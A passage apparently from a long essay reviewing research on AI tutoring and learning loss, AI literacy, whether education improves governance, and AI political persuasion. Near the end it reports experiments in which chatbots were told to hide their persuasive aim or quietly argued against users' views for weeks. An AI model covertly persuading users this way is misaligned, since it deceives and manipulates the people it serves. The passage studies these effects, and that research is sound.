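Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial compares AI tutoring with no extra teaching. Eighteen hours of supervised English with a textbook might also have helped. Many of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery missed the final test, which 64 per cent of the winners took, compared with 50 per cent of the losers. De Simone and colleagues calculated how much this could have distorted the result and still found a gain. But leaving out the largest school cut the effect to about 0.16.

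They equate the gain to between 1.5 and 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that reflects how little these pupils normally learn in a year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. They also project that a full school year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. That assumes the thirty-sixth week would help as much as the sixth, and hardly any education programme has produced gains that large.

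*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run at mostly American universities between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some built tutors that set practice problems, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, and measured learning with exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

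The gain across 7,200 students was 0.32 standard deviations when each student counted equally and 0.26 when each class did. The plausible range for the first figure is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, because there were few classes. Attendance, other signs of engagement, and students' ratings of the courses did not change. One instructor noticed that some students used the tools a lot and the rest used them once.

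Li and colleagues think the tools succeeded because teachers designed them. The trial did not test that, since no group received a standard tool designed by someone else. Instructors who had just rethought their courses may also have taught them better, regardless of the AI. But the trial lasted whole terms and used real exams, which makes it the strongest evidence so far that AI can improve learning in ordinary courses.

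Contractor and Reyes tested whether students need special tools. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI they liked. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest. They also broke the test rules more often, and excluding everyone who admitted doing so reduced the gain to 0.15. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 0.21, though a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

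They also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19. But according to Futurism, the publisher Springer Nature retracted a widely shared study that reported learning benefits from ChatGPT, because discrepancies undermined its analysis.

### Trials in which students learned less

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost reports that about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and the rest without AI.

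An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and pupils with the hints did 127 per cent better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. Those who had received hints scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the plain-chatbot group, according to Contractor and Reyes. The hints therefore undid much of the damage, but the gains in practice were a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

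In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found something similar among American adults. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was later removed without warning. In the better-designed of two experiments on fractions, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the other participants. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

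The 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done equally well on a test beforehand, though people who ask for answers may still differ in other ways from people who ask for hints.

The participants had probably lost the rhythm of the work or their patience with it, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They also had little reason to try, because their pay did not depend on their answers. The experiment shows that relying on AI can quickly reduce effort, but not whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

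The longest study of ordinary AI use, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in one county in central China for up to 30 months. It compared how pupils' results changed after they started using AI with how results changed among pupils who never did. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and the time pupils spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and university took two years to fall by about as much, so a six-week study would have missed most of the loss.

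About four-fifths of the pupils who used AI finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils who didn't use it and still got high marks, which suggests they were handing in AI-generated work. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

This was not a randomised trial, and the size of the effect is hard to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large. The figure is so large partly because averaging a pupil's marks over many subjects narrows the spread of scores. In a single subject, the loss is about half as big. Even so, if the 46 per cent of OECD pupils who use chatbots weekly had each lost 0.7 standard deviations, average PISA scores would have fallen by about 32 points, whereas the average in science hardly changed between 2022 and 2025.

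Pupils also reported when they had started using AI, although teachers told them to look up the date they had registered. Some may have started because they were already falling behind, in which case the estimated harm would include a decline that led to the AI use rather than resulted from it. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting. The study is good evidence that handing homework over to AI is common and harmful, but its estimates of the size of the harm are weak.

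### What separates the two

The obvious difference is whether the AI gives an answer before the learner has tried. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners towards using it for explanation. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the fifth, learners with a structured tutor learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

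Yet in Contractor and Reyes's own trial, undergraduates given an ordinary chatbot with no restrictions learned more than those without one. The students had a fixed 35 minutes, and most used all of it. Those with AI spent less of the time writing and more reading and searching. The students' pay depended on how well they did, and they knew a test was coming. By contrast, Chinese pupils who finished their homework early could do as they liked with the time they saved, and presumably few spent it on more homework.

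Finished work can be a misleading guide to what students can do unaided. Undergraduates who had AI do the writing for them produced first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, they did no better than those students and possibly a little worse. Only 9 per cent of the AI users worked purely in this way, too few for a precise estimate, but the fall was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

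These differences suggest that schools can do a good deal without waiting for better software. They can have pupils write in class, base marks on work done without AI, and set chatbots to require an attempt before helping. Pupils can still open an ordinary chatbot at home, so a well-designed AI tutor protects learning only if pupils have a reason to prefer it.

AI may widen the gap between pupils when it works as a tutor and narrow it when it does their homework. In Nigeria, pupils who were richer or had done better at school gained more from the sessions, perhaps because poorer pupils were using a computer for almost the first time. In the Chinese study, high achievers lost more than others, so the gap would narrow only because stronger pupils were set back further.

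### Losing skills at work

Adults learn most of what they know about a job by doing it, but employers want the work finished whether or not anyone learns from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave a random half an AI assistant. Anthropic reports on its website that the AI group then averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for the group that wrote the code by hand. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why a program fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

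A blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the two groups worked under conditions too different to compare. Random assignment makes a large difference in ability between the groups unlikely, but it cannot correct for differences in their working conditions other than the AI itself. The experiment was also small. Its result still agrees with those from classrooms, and developers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who only had it write the code.

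People who already know a job may lose skill too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found a growth in 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The doctors may have stopped looking as hard, but the study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could be partly responsible.

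Other evidence is more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which, after using an AI assistant, senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own, while junior ones did not. This may be because people need to know a subject fairly well before they can learn from AI's version of their work. But Contractor and Reyes also cite Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, who found that adults with little education kept some of their improvement after losing access to AI.

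These studies cover small groups over short periods. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. AI companies' logs record what people do with AI's help, but not whether they could do it alone. If a junior accountant closes twice as many accounts this year, the log looks the same whether she is learning the trade or forgetting it. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

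The loss would matter most for the people who are supposed to supervise AI. Firms already seem to be hiring fewer beginners, and those they hire may learn less from each year of work. A company might not notice the loss until its senior staff retired or a system failed in a way that none of the remaining staff could diagnose.

### What governments teach as AI literacy

Many governments have responded by adding AI to what schools teach. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* cites a 2025 European study in which 10 of 23 countries had made generative AI a formal part of their education strategies. Requirements for schools vary a good deal between programmes.

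The OECD and the European Commission have written a common framework for primary and secondary schools. The draft they published in May 2025 lists 22 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Managing AI includes deciding which parts of a task to give it and which to keep. The framework describes what pupils should know, but each country still has to find the lessons, the teachers and the time. China issued its own framework, with 12 indicators, on 30 November 2026, and it is too new to have results. In the United States, 37 states have issued guidance on AI in schools, which is weaker than a curriculum because districts can ignore it.

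Estonia has gone furthest in putting AI tools into classrooms. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025, aiming to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to chatbots and to train their teachers to use them. Estonian pupils took the PISA tests before the programme started, so their excellent results are not evidence for it.

There is little evidence yet that any national programme works. The most relevant trial result comes from Nigeria, where six weeks of guided sessions raised pupils' knowledge of AI by 0.31 standard deviations, a larger gain than in English. But the test was multiple-choice, and someone can know that chatbots invent facts without noticing when one does. Short courses for adults showed the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. Advice on how to study with AI has had mixed results. One experiment that Contractor and Reyes reviewed found that written guidance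 raised later scores by 0.22 standard deviations, while the written advice that reduced pasting did not improve exam scores.

The footnote on PISA suggests a cheaper approach, which is to teach students to judge online information in general. If practice in this older skill is associated with better science scores and practice in judging AI output is not, the older skill may be more worth teaching. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with AI literacy's dependence on reading and subject knowledge.

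Teachers would have to deliver all of this, and many are not ready. Head teachers in OECD countries were less likely in 2025 than in 2022 to say their staff had the skills to use digital devices in lessons. Poorer pupils were less likely to have practised checking an AI's answer at school, and they are also less likely to have someone at home who can check one.

### Whether students will keep studying

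Even a perfect AI tutor needs a pupil who wants to learn. Many people study in order to earn more. Graduates still earn far more than other workers, but the college wage premium has been falling. If AI did most skilled work, the financial reason to study would weaken for everyone.

Families respond to what schooling is worth, as Indian farmers did when new seeds made education more profitable. Beliefs about the future matter as well as actual wages. The economist Robert Jensen found that boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much finishing secondary school would raise their earnings. When he told a random group of them the true figure, they stayed in school for an extra 0.20 to 0.35 years on average. Conversely, constant talk of AI replacing graduates might lead teenagers to give up on school years before wages justified it, which would leave them badly placed if the predictions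 proved wrong.

Students who stay may also learn less. In the essay example, L includes whatever the knowledge will earn the student later. If those earnings fall while the certificate keeps its value, more students will think it worthwhile to hand the work to a chatbot. This would not show up in enrolment figures. Employers would eventually find that they could infer less about applicants from their degrees and might test them directly, which would restore some of the reason to learn.

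Schools could make matters worse by teaching whatever AI teaches best. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) considers the possibility that AI helps most with teaching the skills it can perform itself. A school that follows its test results would then move pupils towards work that is losing its value. For part of the research, a language model compared pairs of skills by how much AI would improve the teaching of each. This is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible because coding exercises and grammar drills have clear right answers, which makes them easy for software both to teach and to do.

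People also learn for reasons that have nothing to do with pay. Chess is more popular than ever, decades after computers became unbeatable at it. The undergraduates who could use AI enjoyed the task 11 per cent more than the others, and in PISA the pupils who used chatbots daily reported more curiosity than those who used them less. The PISA result could mean that AI makes pupils more curious or that curious pupils are drawn to AI.

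But chess players choose to learn chess, whereas broad education has to reach people who would rather do something else. It has always relied on compulsion and the promise of a better job. Compulsory schooling will keep most children in class whatever happens to wages, and good teachers can interest many of them. Retraining at 45 is voluntary, so an adult who sees no job at the end of a course will probably not enrol.

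## Whether educated citizens govern technology better

If AI takes over much skilled work, better government may become one of the strongest reasons left for educating everyone. The argument depends on four steps: schooling gives people political knowledge and sound judgement, those people take part in politics, their participation makes officials answerable, and answerable officials make better rules for AI. If each step passed on half of an improvement, only a sixteenth of the original improvement would reach AI policy. People can sometimes influence policy more directly, for example by complaining to a regulator without first winning an election, but the evidence for most of the steps is mixed.

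### Schooling, knowledge and voting

In any given year, American graduates know much more about politics than people who left school early. But the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter reported in 1996 that Americans knew roughly as much about politics as they had in the 1940s, despite spending years longer in school. This may be partly because people who would have followed politics anyway tend to stay in school longer, or the decline of newspapers may have cancelled out what extra schooling added.

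*Are There Civic Returns to Education?* (Dee, 2003) gets round the first problem by using differences in schooling that had little to do with people's interest in politics. Only some American teenagers lived near a two-year college, and some states restricted child labour more than others, which kept teenagers in class. Dee found that additional schooling made people considerably more likely to vote and to support free speech, and that it made them read newspapers more often.

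*Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos) compares people whom school-leaving laws affected differently. More schooling increased political interest in both the United States and Britain, but it raised turnout only in the United States. One likely reason is that Americans generally had to register themselves to vote, whereas British officials sent registration forms to every household. If schooling raises turnout mostly by helping people register, a government could get the same result by simplifying registration.

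Later studies often found no effect. Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz (2011) looked at American men who went to college to avoid being sent to Vietnam, and found no sign that the extra education made them vote more. Thomas Siedler found none when West German states lengthened compulsory schooling after the Second World War, and Panu Pelkonen found none after a similar reform in Norway. Turnout in West Germany and Norway was already high, which left little room for schooling to raise it, but that doesn't explain the result for the American men.

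Education might also increase voting by raising people's social position. Graduates tend to know politically active people, and parties try harder to contact them. If that is why graduates vote more, a degree makes its holder more likely to vote partly by raising their position relative to others, so giving everyone a degree would raise turnout much less. Signalling creates a similar problem in the labour market.

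The quality of schooling may matter more than the quantity. In *Why Does Education Increase Voting?*, Cohodes and Feigenbaum studied charter schools in Boston, which are publicly funded but independently run and admit pupils by lottery when they have too many applicants. Attending one raised the share of pupils who voted in their first presidential election from 36 to 42 per cent. Girls accounted for the whole increase. Registration did not rise, so the schools did not increase voting by getting more pupils registered. Cohodes and Feigenbaum think the schools helped partly by strengthening habits such as persistence, so the result is weak evidence that the new voters understood politics any better.

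A country can also bring poorly educated people into politics without educating them. In the 1990s Brazil replaced paper ballots, on which voters had to write a candidate's name or number, with machines that displayed the candidate's photograph. Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found that far fewer people spoiled their ballots, that state governments then spent more on public health care, and that poorly educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. Those voters evidently knew enough about what they needed. However, people experience health care for themselves, unlike the safety testing of an AI model.

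### Complaints and the behaviour of officials

Citizens can hold officials to account between elections by complaining about them. *Education, Complaints, and Accountability* (Botero, Ponce and Shleifer, 2013) starts from the fact that better-educated countries have better governments, among dictatorships as well as democracies. Voting cannot explain the pattern among dictatorships. Surveys show that within countries, educated people are more likely to report official misconduct, crime and corruption.

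Botero and colleagues point out that a complaint can matter even if it will probably fail, because officials face many of them. Suppose an official demands bribes from 200 people a year, and each complaint has a 1 per cent chance of getting him punished. If 5 per cent of his victims complain, he faces ten complaints and a 10 per cent chance of punishment. If 20 per cent complain, the chance rises to 33 per cent. He may then stop asking anyone for bribes, including people who would never have complained. Comparing educated and uneducated people within one town would miss this shared benefit.

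The surveys show that educated people complain more, but the argument also requires that their complaints improve government. Complaining may make sense where government already works well, and officials may listen more readily to a lawyer than to a street trader. Education would then increase complaints without improving government.

People can complain only if they know something has gone wrong, and AI makes that harder to know. A driver knows when a policeman has asked for a bribe, but a job applicant seldom knows that software rejected her, let alone that it rejected others like her. Even when people know they have been wronged, the injustice can last for years. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on software that scored families for risk, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many protested and went to court, but they lacked access to the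 files, and for years the judges sided with the authority without questioning its files. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

### Education and democracy

Edward Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Andrei Shleifer proposed in *Why Does Democracy Need Education?* (2007) that schooling helps democracies survive by teaching people to cooperate. A dictator can reward a small group of supporters generously, so each has a strong reason to fight for him. Democracy benefits many more people, but each gains little by defending it and may stay at home. Schooling makes organising with others easier and more rewarding, which helps the larger side more.

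Suppose 20,000 well-paid men back a coup in a country of a million adults. If 1 per cent of the other adults resist, the plotters outnumber them by about two to one, but if 4 per cent resist, the plotters are outnumbered by about the same margin. A fairly small change in people's willingness to resist could therefore decide which government survives.

Educated countries are indeed much more democratic on average. In *From Education to Democracy?* (2005), however, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared showed that this link disappears when each country is compared with its own past. They estimated an equation of this form:

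D(i,t) = αD(i,t−1) + γE(i,t−1) + δ(i) + μ(t) + error

D is how democratic country i is in period t, and E is its average schooling. μ captures changes that affect all countries in a period, such as the end of the Cold War. The country fixed effect, δ, is a separate constant for each country that accounts for everything about it that stays the same, including its colonial history. γ then measures whether a country that adds more schooling than others later becomes more democratic than its own past and the worldwide trend would predict.

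In 1970, one imaginary country has eight years of schooling and a democracy score of 0.7, while another has two years and a score of 0.3. Comparing them suggests that each year of schooling adds about 0.07 to the score. By 2000, the first has ten years of schooling and a score of 0.9, and the second has six years and a score of 0.5. The second country added twice as much schooling, but both scores rose by 0.2, so the estimated benefit of schooling with fixed effects is zero.

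Acemoglu and colleagues found much the same in real data. They attribute it to events long ago that set some countries on a path towards both schools and elections, and others on a path towards neither. Similarly, countries with good schools may write good AI laws because they have had competent governments for a century.

Fixed effects can also hide a real relationship, because errors in the schooling records can obscure the real changes, as they may have done in the studies of economic growth. Matteo Bobba and Decio Coviello (2007) used a different statistical method on similar data and found that education did predict democracy. Amparo Castelló-Climent (2008) found that the schooling of the majority mattered more for democracy than the average, which a small university-educated elite can raise on its own. Her result best supports the case for broad education, though it relies on comparing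 countries that differ in many ways.

An experiment in Kenya avoided this difficulty. A charity offered girls in randomly chosen primary schools scholarships for doing well in their exams, and the offer raised test scores and secondary schooling. Willa Friedman, Michael Kremer, Edward Miguel and Rebecca Thornton interviewed the girls as young women for *Education as Liberation?* (2011). Those from the scholarship schools knew more about politics and were less willing to accept domestic violence or defer to authority. But they were no more active in their communities and no more likely to say they would vote, and they were more likely to think political violence could be justified.

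In a country where the authorities behave badly, being less deferential may be a sign of good judgement. But the experiment weakens the case that education improves government through political participation, because education increased the women's knowledge and independence of mind without leading them to participate more in ordinary politics. Kenya had a violently disputed election in December 2007, so they may have had good reason to doubt that voting would achieve much.

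Schools can also teach obedience, and governments have often built them for that purpose. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan compiled two centuries of records on primary schooling. In a 2021 article, she found that becoming a democracy did little, on average, to expand primary schooling, because autocracies had usually enrolled most children already. She later argued that rulers turned to mass schooling when unrest among ordinary people frightened them. After a civil war in 1859, for example, Chile's government expanded primary schools more in the provinces that had rebelled than in the others. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, which Paglayan also attributes to fear of peasant revolts.

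A government's motives in 1859 need not determine what its schools do today, and children taught to read the catechism can later read pamphlets. But what schools teach affects what people believe. China introduced new politics textbooks in different provinces in different years, which let Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) compare students who had used the old and new books. Those who used the new books trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. An AI course could likewise teach pupils to check a chatbot's sources without encouraging them to question a ministry's use of facial recognition.

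### Telling true from false

Small improvements in voters' judgement could make the majority much more likely to choose well. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why in 1785. Suppose 1,001 people choose between two policies, one of which is better. If each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. If better education raises each person's chance to 53 per cent, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if a misleading campaign lowers each person's chance to 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time. The calculation fails when people tend to make the same mistake, perhaps because they all asked the same chatbot.

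More years of schooling evidently do not reliably help people recognise false news. Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2024) combined 31 experiments in which more than 11,000 Americans judged whether headlines were true. Education had no clear effect on their accuracy. People who were better at analytical thinking, which means stopping to question an answer that first seems right, were more accurate. Judging isolated headlines in an online survey is rather artificial, and education may help in ways these experiments did not measure, such as by steering people towards better newspapers.

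Direct teaching has had some success. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between Americans' accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 per cent. The gap grew by 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians recruited online, but the tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. People there also used social media less, so education may not be the reason, though it is plausible that written tips are more useful to people who read easily. The American gains had shrunk some weeks later.

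Longer courses are better at teaching people to recognise false information. During India's 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan gave people in the state of Bihar an hour of training at home and found no overall improvement. Supporters of the governing party became worse at identifying false stories that favoured it. She and other researchers later worked with the state government to test a course of classroom sessions, held over several months, with about 13,500 pupils. The pupils became better at telling true from false information and were still better four months afterwards. They also improved at judging political stories, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved too. This is the best evidence that ordinary schools can teach the skill to children who are not especially privileged, although four months is too short to show whether it lasts through adult life.

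Another method, "inoculation", shows people a weak example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers tested within a day were about 5 percentage points better than non-viewers at identifying the techniques. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that people who had played an inoculation game kept the benefit for three months if researchers tested them regularly, but otherwise lost much of it within two months. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of such games and concluded that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true as well as false. A school that tested pupils only on false stories could easily mistake this suspicion for success.

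### When knowledge divides people

On some questions, knowing more makes people disagree more. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed this with a puzzle about a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75 per cent of the users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Many people decide that it works because they notice that 223 is the largest number.

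The researchers then gave other people the same numbers, but presented them as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people had done better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun version, they did much better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than the least numerate did. Kahan's explanation is that an individual voter can do almost nothing about gun crime but can easily lose friends by holding the wrong opinion about it, so numerate people benefit from using their skill to defend their side.

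In surveys, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) similarly found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided by politics or religion over climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem-cell research. They found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Education seems to widen disagreement over a technology only after people's views on it have become tied to their political identity.

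Later work has weakened Kahan's explanation. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the gun experiment with a larger sample in 2021, they did not find that numerate people were clearly more biased than others. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about the facts. Someone who has read a lot about guns has more reason to doubt a surprising table, even if she cares only about the truth. Surveys like Drummond and Fischhoff's cannot separate the two explanations, but under either one, more education would not bring the two sides together.

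Whether AI becomes a partisan issue matters for AI policy. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. While that lasts, teaching people about AI can probably change their minds. If one party comes to support AI and the other to oppose it, the same lessons may just give each side better arguments for the position it already holds.

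### Education against AI persuasion

Most of this research concerns headlines and adverts, whereas an AI system can respond to each objection as it comes up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The debaters chose the policies, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

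AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have said, did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

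False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the number of claims mattered more than their truth. People could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. This is a hard case for education because schools teach people to prefer arguments that cite evidence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian experiment in which chatbots arguing for rival candidates left their listeners about 10 points apart. The difference fell to about 4 points when the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts.

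Knowing more about the subject seems to have protected people a little from AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less, though this doesn't show how far either group moved in total. Of the thirteen other characteristics they tested, some of them demographic, only people's initial opinion of the policy made a clear difference to AI's lead. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, people who knew little about politics were the easiest to persuade. Lin and colleagues also found that, of 19 characteristics including education, trust in AI best predicted how far Canadians moved. In Poland the best predictor was age, with older people moving less.

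There is some evidence that political knowledge protects people from being persuaded by chatbots, but hardly any that schooling alone does. Even well-informed people shifted their views, and nobody can be well informed about every subject a chatbot might try to persuade them on.

A short warning achieved more in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Some participants were told that chatbots can have motives of their own and may present one side of an issue. This cut the chatbot's effect on their opinions by about 48 per cent, and did not clearly reduce their general trust in AI. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. This is encouraging for schools, because teachers cannot know which chatbots their pupils will use. But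 participants read the warning immediately before the conversation and answered the questions immediately afterwards, so a lesson at age 15 may do little to protect a voter at 40.

The effect of a warning depends on what it discloses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a British experiment in which a chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label added little new information, since at least 98 per cent of participants without it had realised they were talking to an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also argued back more and had a lower opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot.

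Suspicion can also keep people from giving up false beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), chatbots tried to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive, so more of them kept their misconceptions. A useful education in AI would have to teach people when to be suspicious, but no experiment has yet shown how to do that for AI that is trying to persuade them.

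The danger outside the laboratory may be much smaller than these results suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people chatbots for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. People rarely ask a chatbot to change their minds, and they can end the conversation if it tries. In the debating study, the effect of AI also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

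Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every political campaign can now buy it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people running a covert campaign would not publish their results. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election if a popular assistant moved all its users in the same direction. Still, people's limited interest in talking about politics probably protects them more than their education does.

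### From informed citizens to AI policy

The last question is whether people who know more about AI support better policies for it. Researchers have no agreed measure of a good AI policy, so they usually study whether knowledge changes what people want. More educated people do tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, 57 per cent of graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29 per cent of people with no more than a high-school education. Graduates expected to gain from AI then, and some may feel differently now that it threatens their jobs.

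Opinions about regulating AI vary much less with knowledge than opinions about its effects do. In a 2025 report, Pew compared the American public with more than 1,000 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Yet 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. If knowledge made the experts more hopeful, it did not make them want weaker rules. Many of them also earn their living from AI, which could explain their hopefulness just as well.

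Citizens' assemblies show more clearly what learning does, because ordinary people spend days hearing from experts and questioning them. In 2019 two British juries of 18 people each considered whether AI should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For choosing job applicants and dealing with offenders, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. A yes-or-no survey question would have missed this sensible distinction. The jurors had no special education, but they did have five days, good information and a reason to pay attention.

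Participants in larger exercises have given similarly conditional answers. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots online. Most were willing to let chatbots behave like humans, as long as users knew they were dealing with AI. European law has required such disclosure since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure does not reduce a chatbot's power to persuade, though users may have a right to know anyway. Discussion can establish what people want a rule to achieve, but governments also need experiments to find out whether the rule works, and staff who will read the results.

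The main argument for putting expertise among officials ahead of knowledge among voters is that officials write the detailed rules, and each has far more influence than a voter, whose chance of deciding a national election is tiny. Training officials also takes far less working time. A two-week course for 5,000 officials takes 50,000 working days, while a one-day course for 50 million voters takes a thousand times as many. Officials also sometimes act on what they learn. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

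For politicians, general education seems to matter less than specific knowledge. Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) compared politicians with and without degrees in several settings, including close elections to the US Congress and corruption audits of Brazilian mayors, and found that those with degrees did no better. A minister with a history degree and one who left school at 16 are about equally unable to assess a safety test for an AI model, and both need someone in the department who can.

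Expert officials may still serve the wrong people. The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the knowledge about it, so regulators have to hire from them or rely on what they disclose. An official who hopes to work for one of these companies later has a reason to regulate it leniently. Reminder letters were also an easy test, because mayors want tax revenue and no powerful company objected. When a rule would cost a large firm money, officials may need public pressure before they act on what they know.

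Voters can put pressure on a government over AI without understanding how a model works. They need to know which minister is responsible, what the government promised and whether it kept the promise, and they need newspapers or campaign groups that can read the technical reports for them. A few thousand well-informed people can do much of the checking, as long as many others can understand the findings and care enough to act on them.

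## Why education may not prevent concentrated power

Officials and company directors respond to public pressure because they have something to lose by ignoring it. They need people to do the work, pay the taxes and, in a crisis, follow orders. The main objection to relying on education as a check on power is that AI could end this need. It has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners pay for people's education because they need their work and taxes.
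2. Advanced AI could remove that need.
3. People who are not needed lose their power to bargain.
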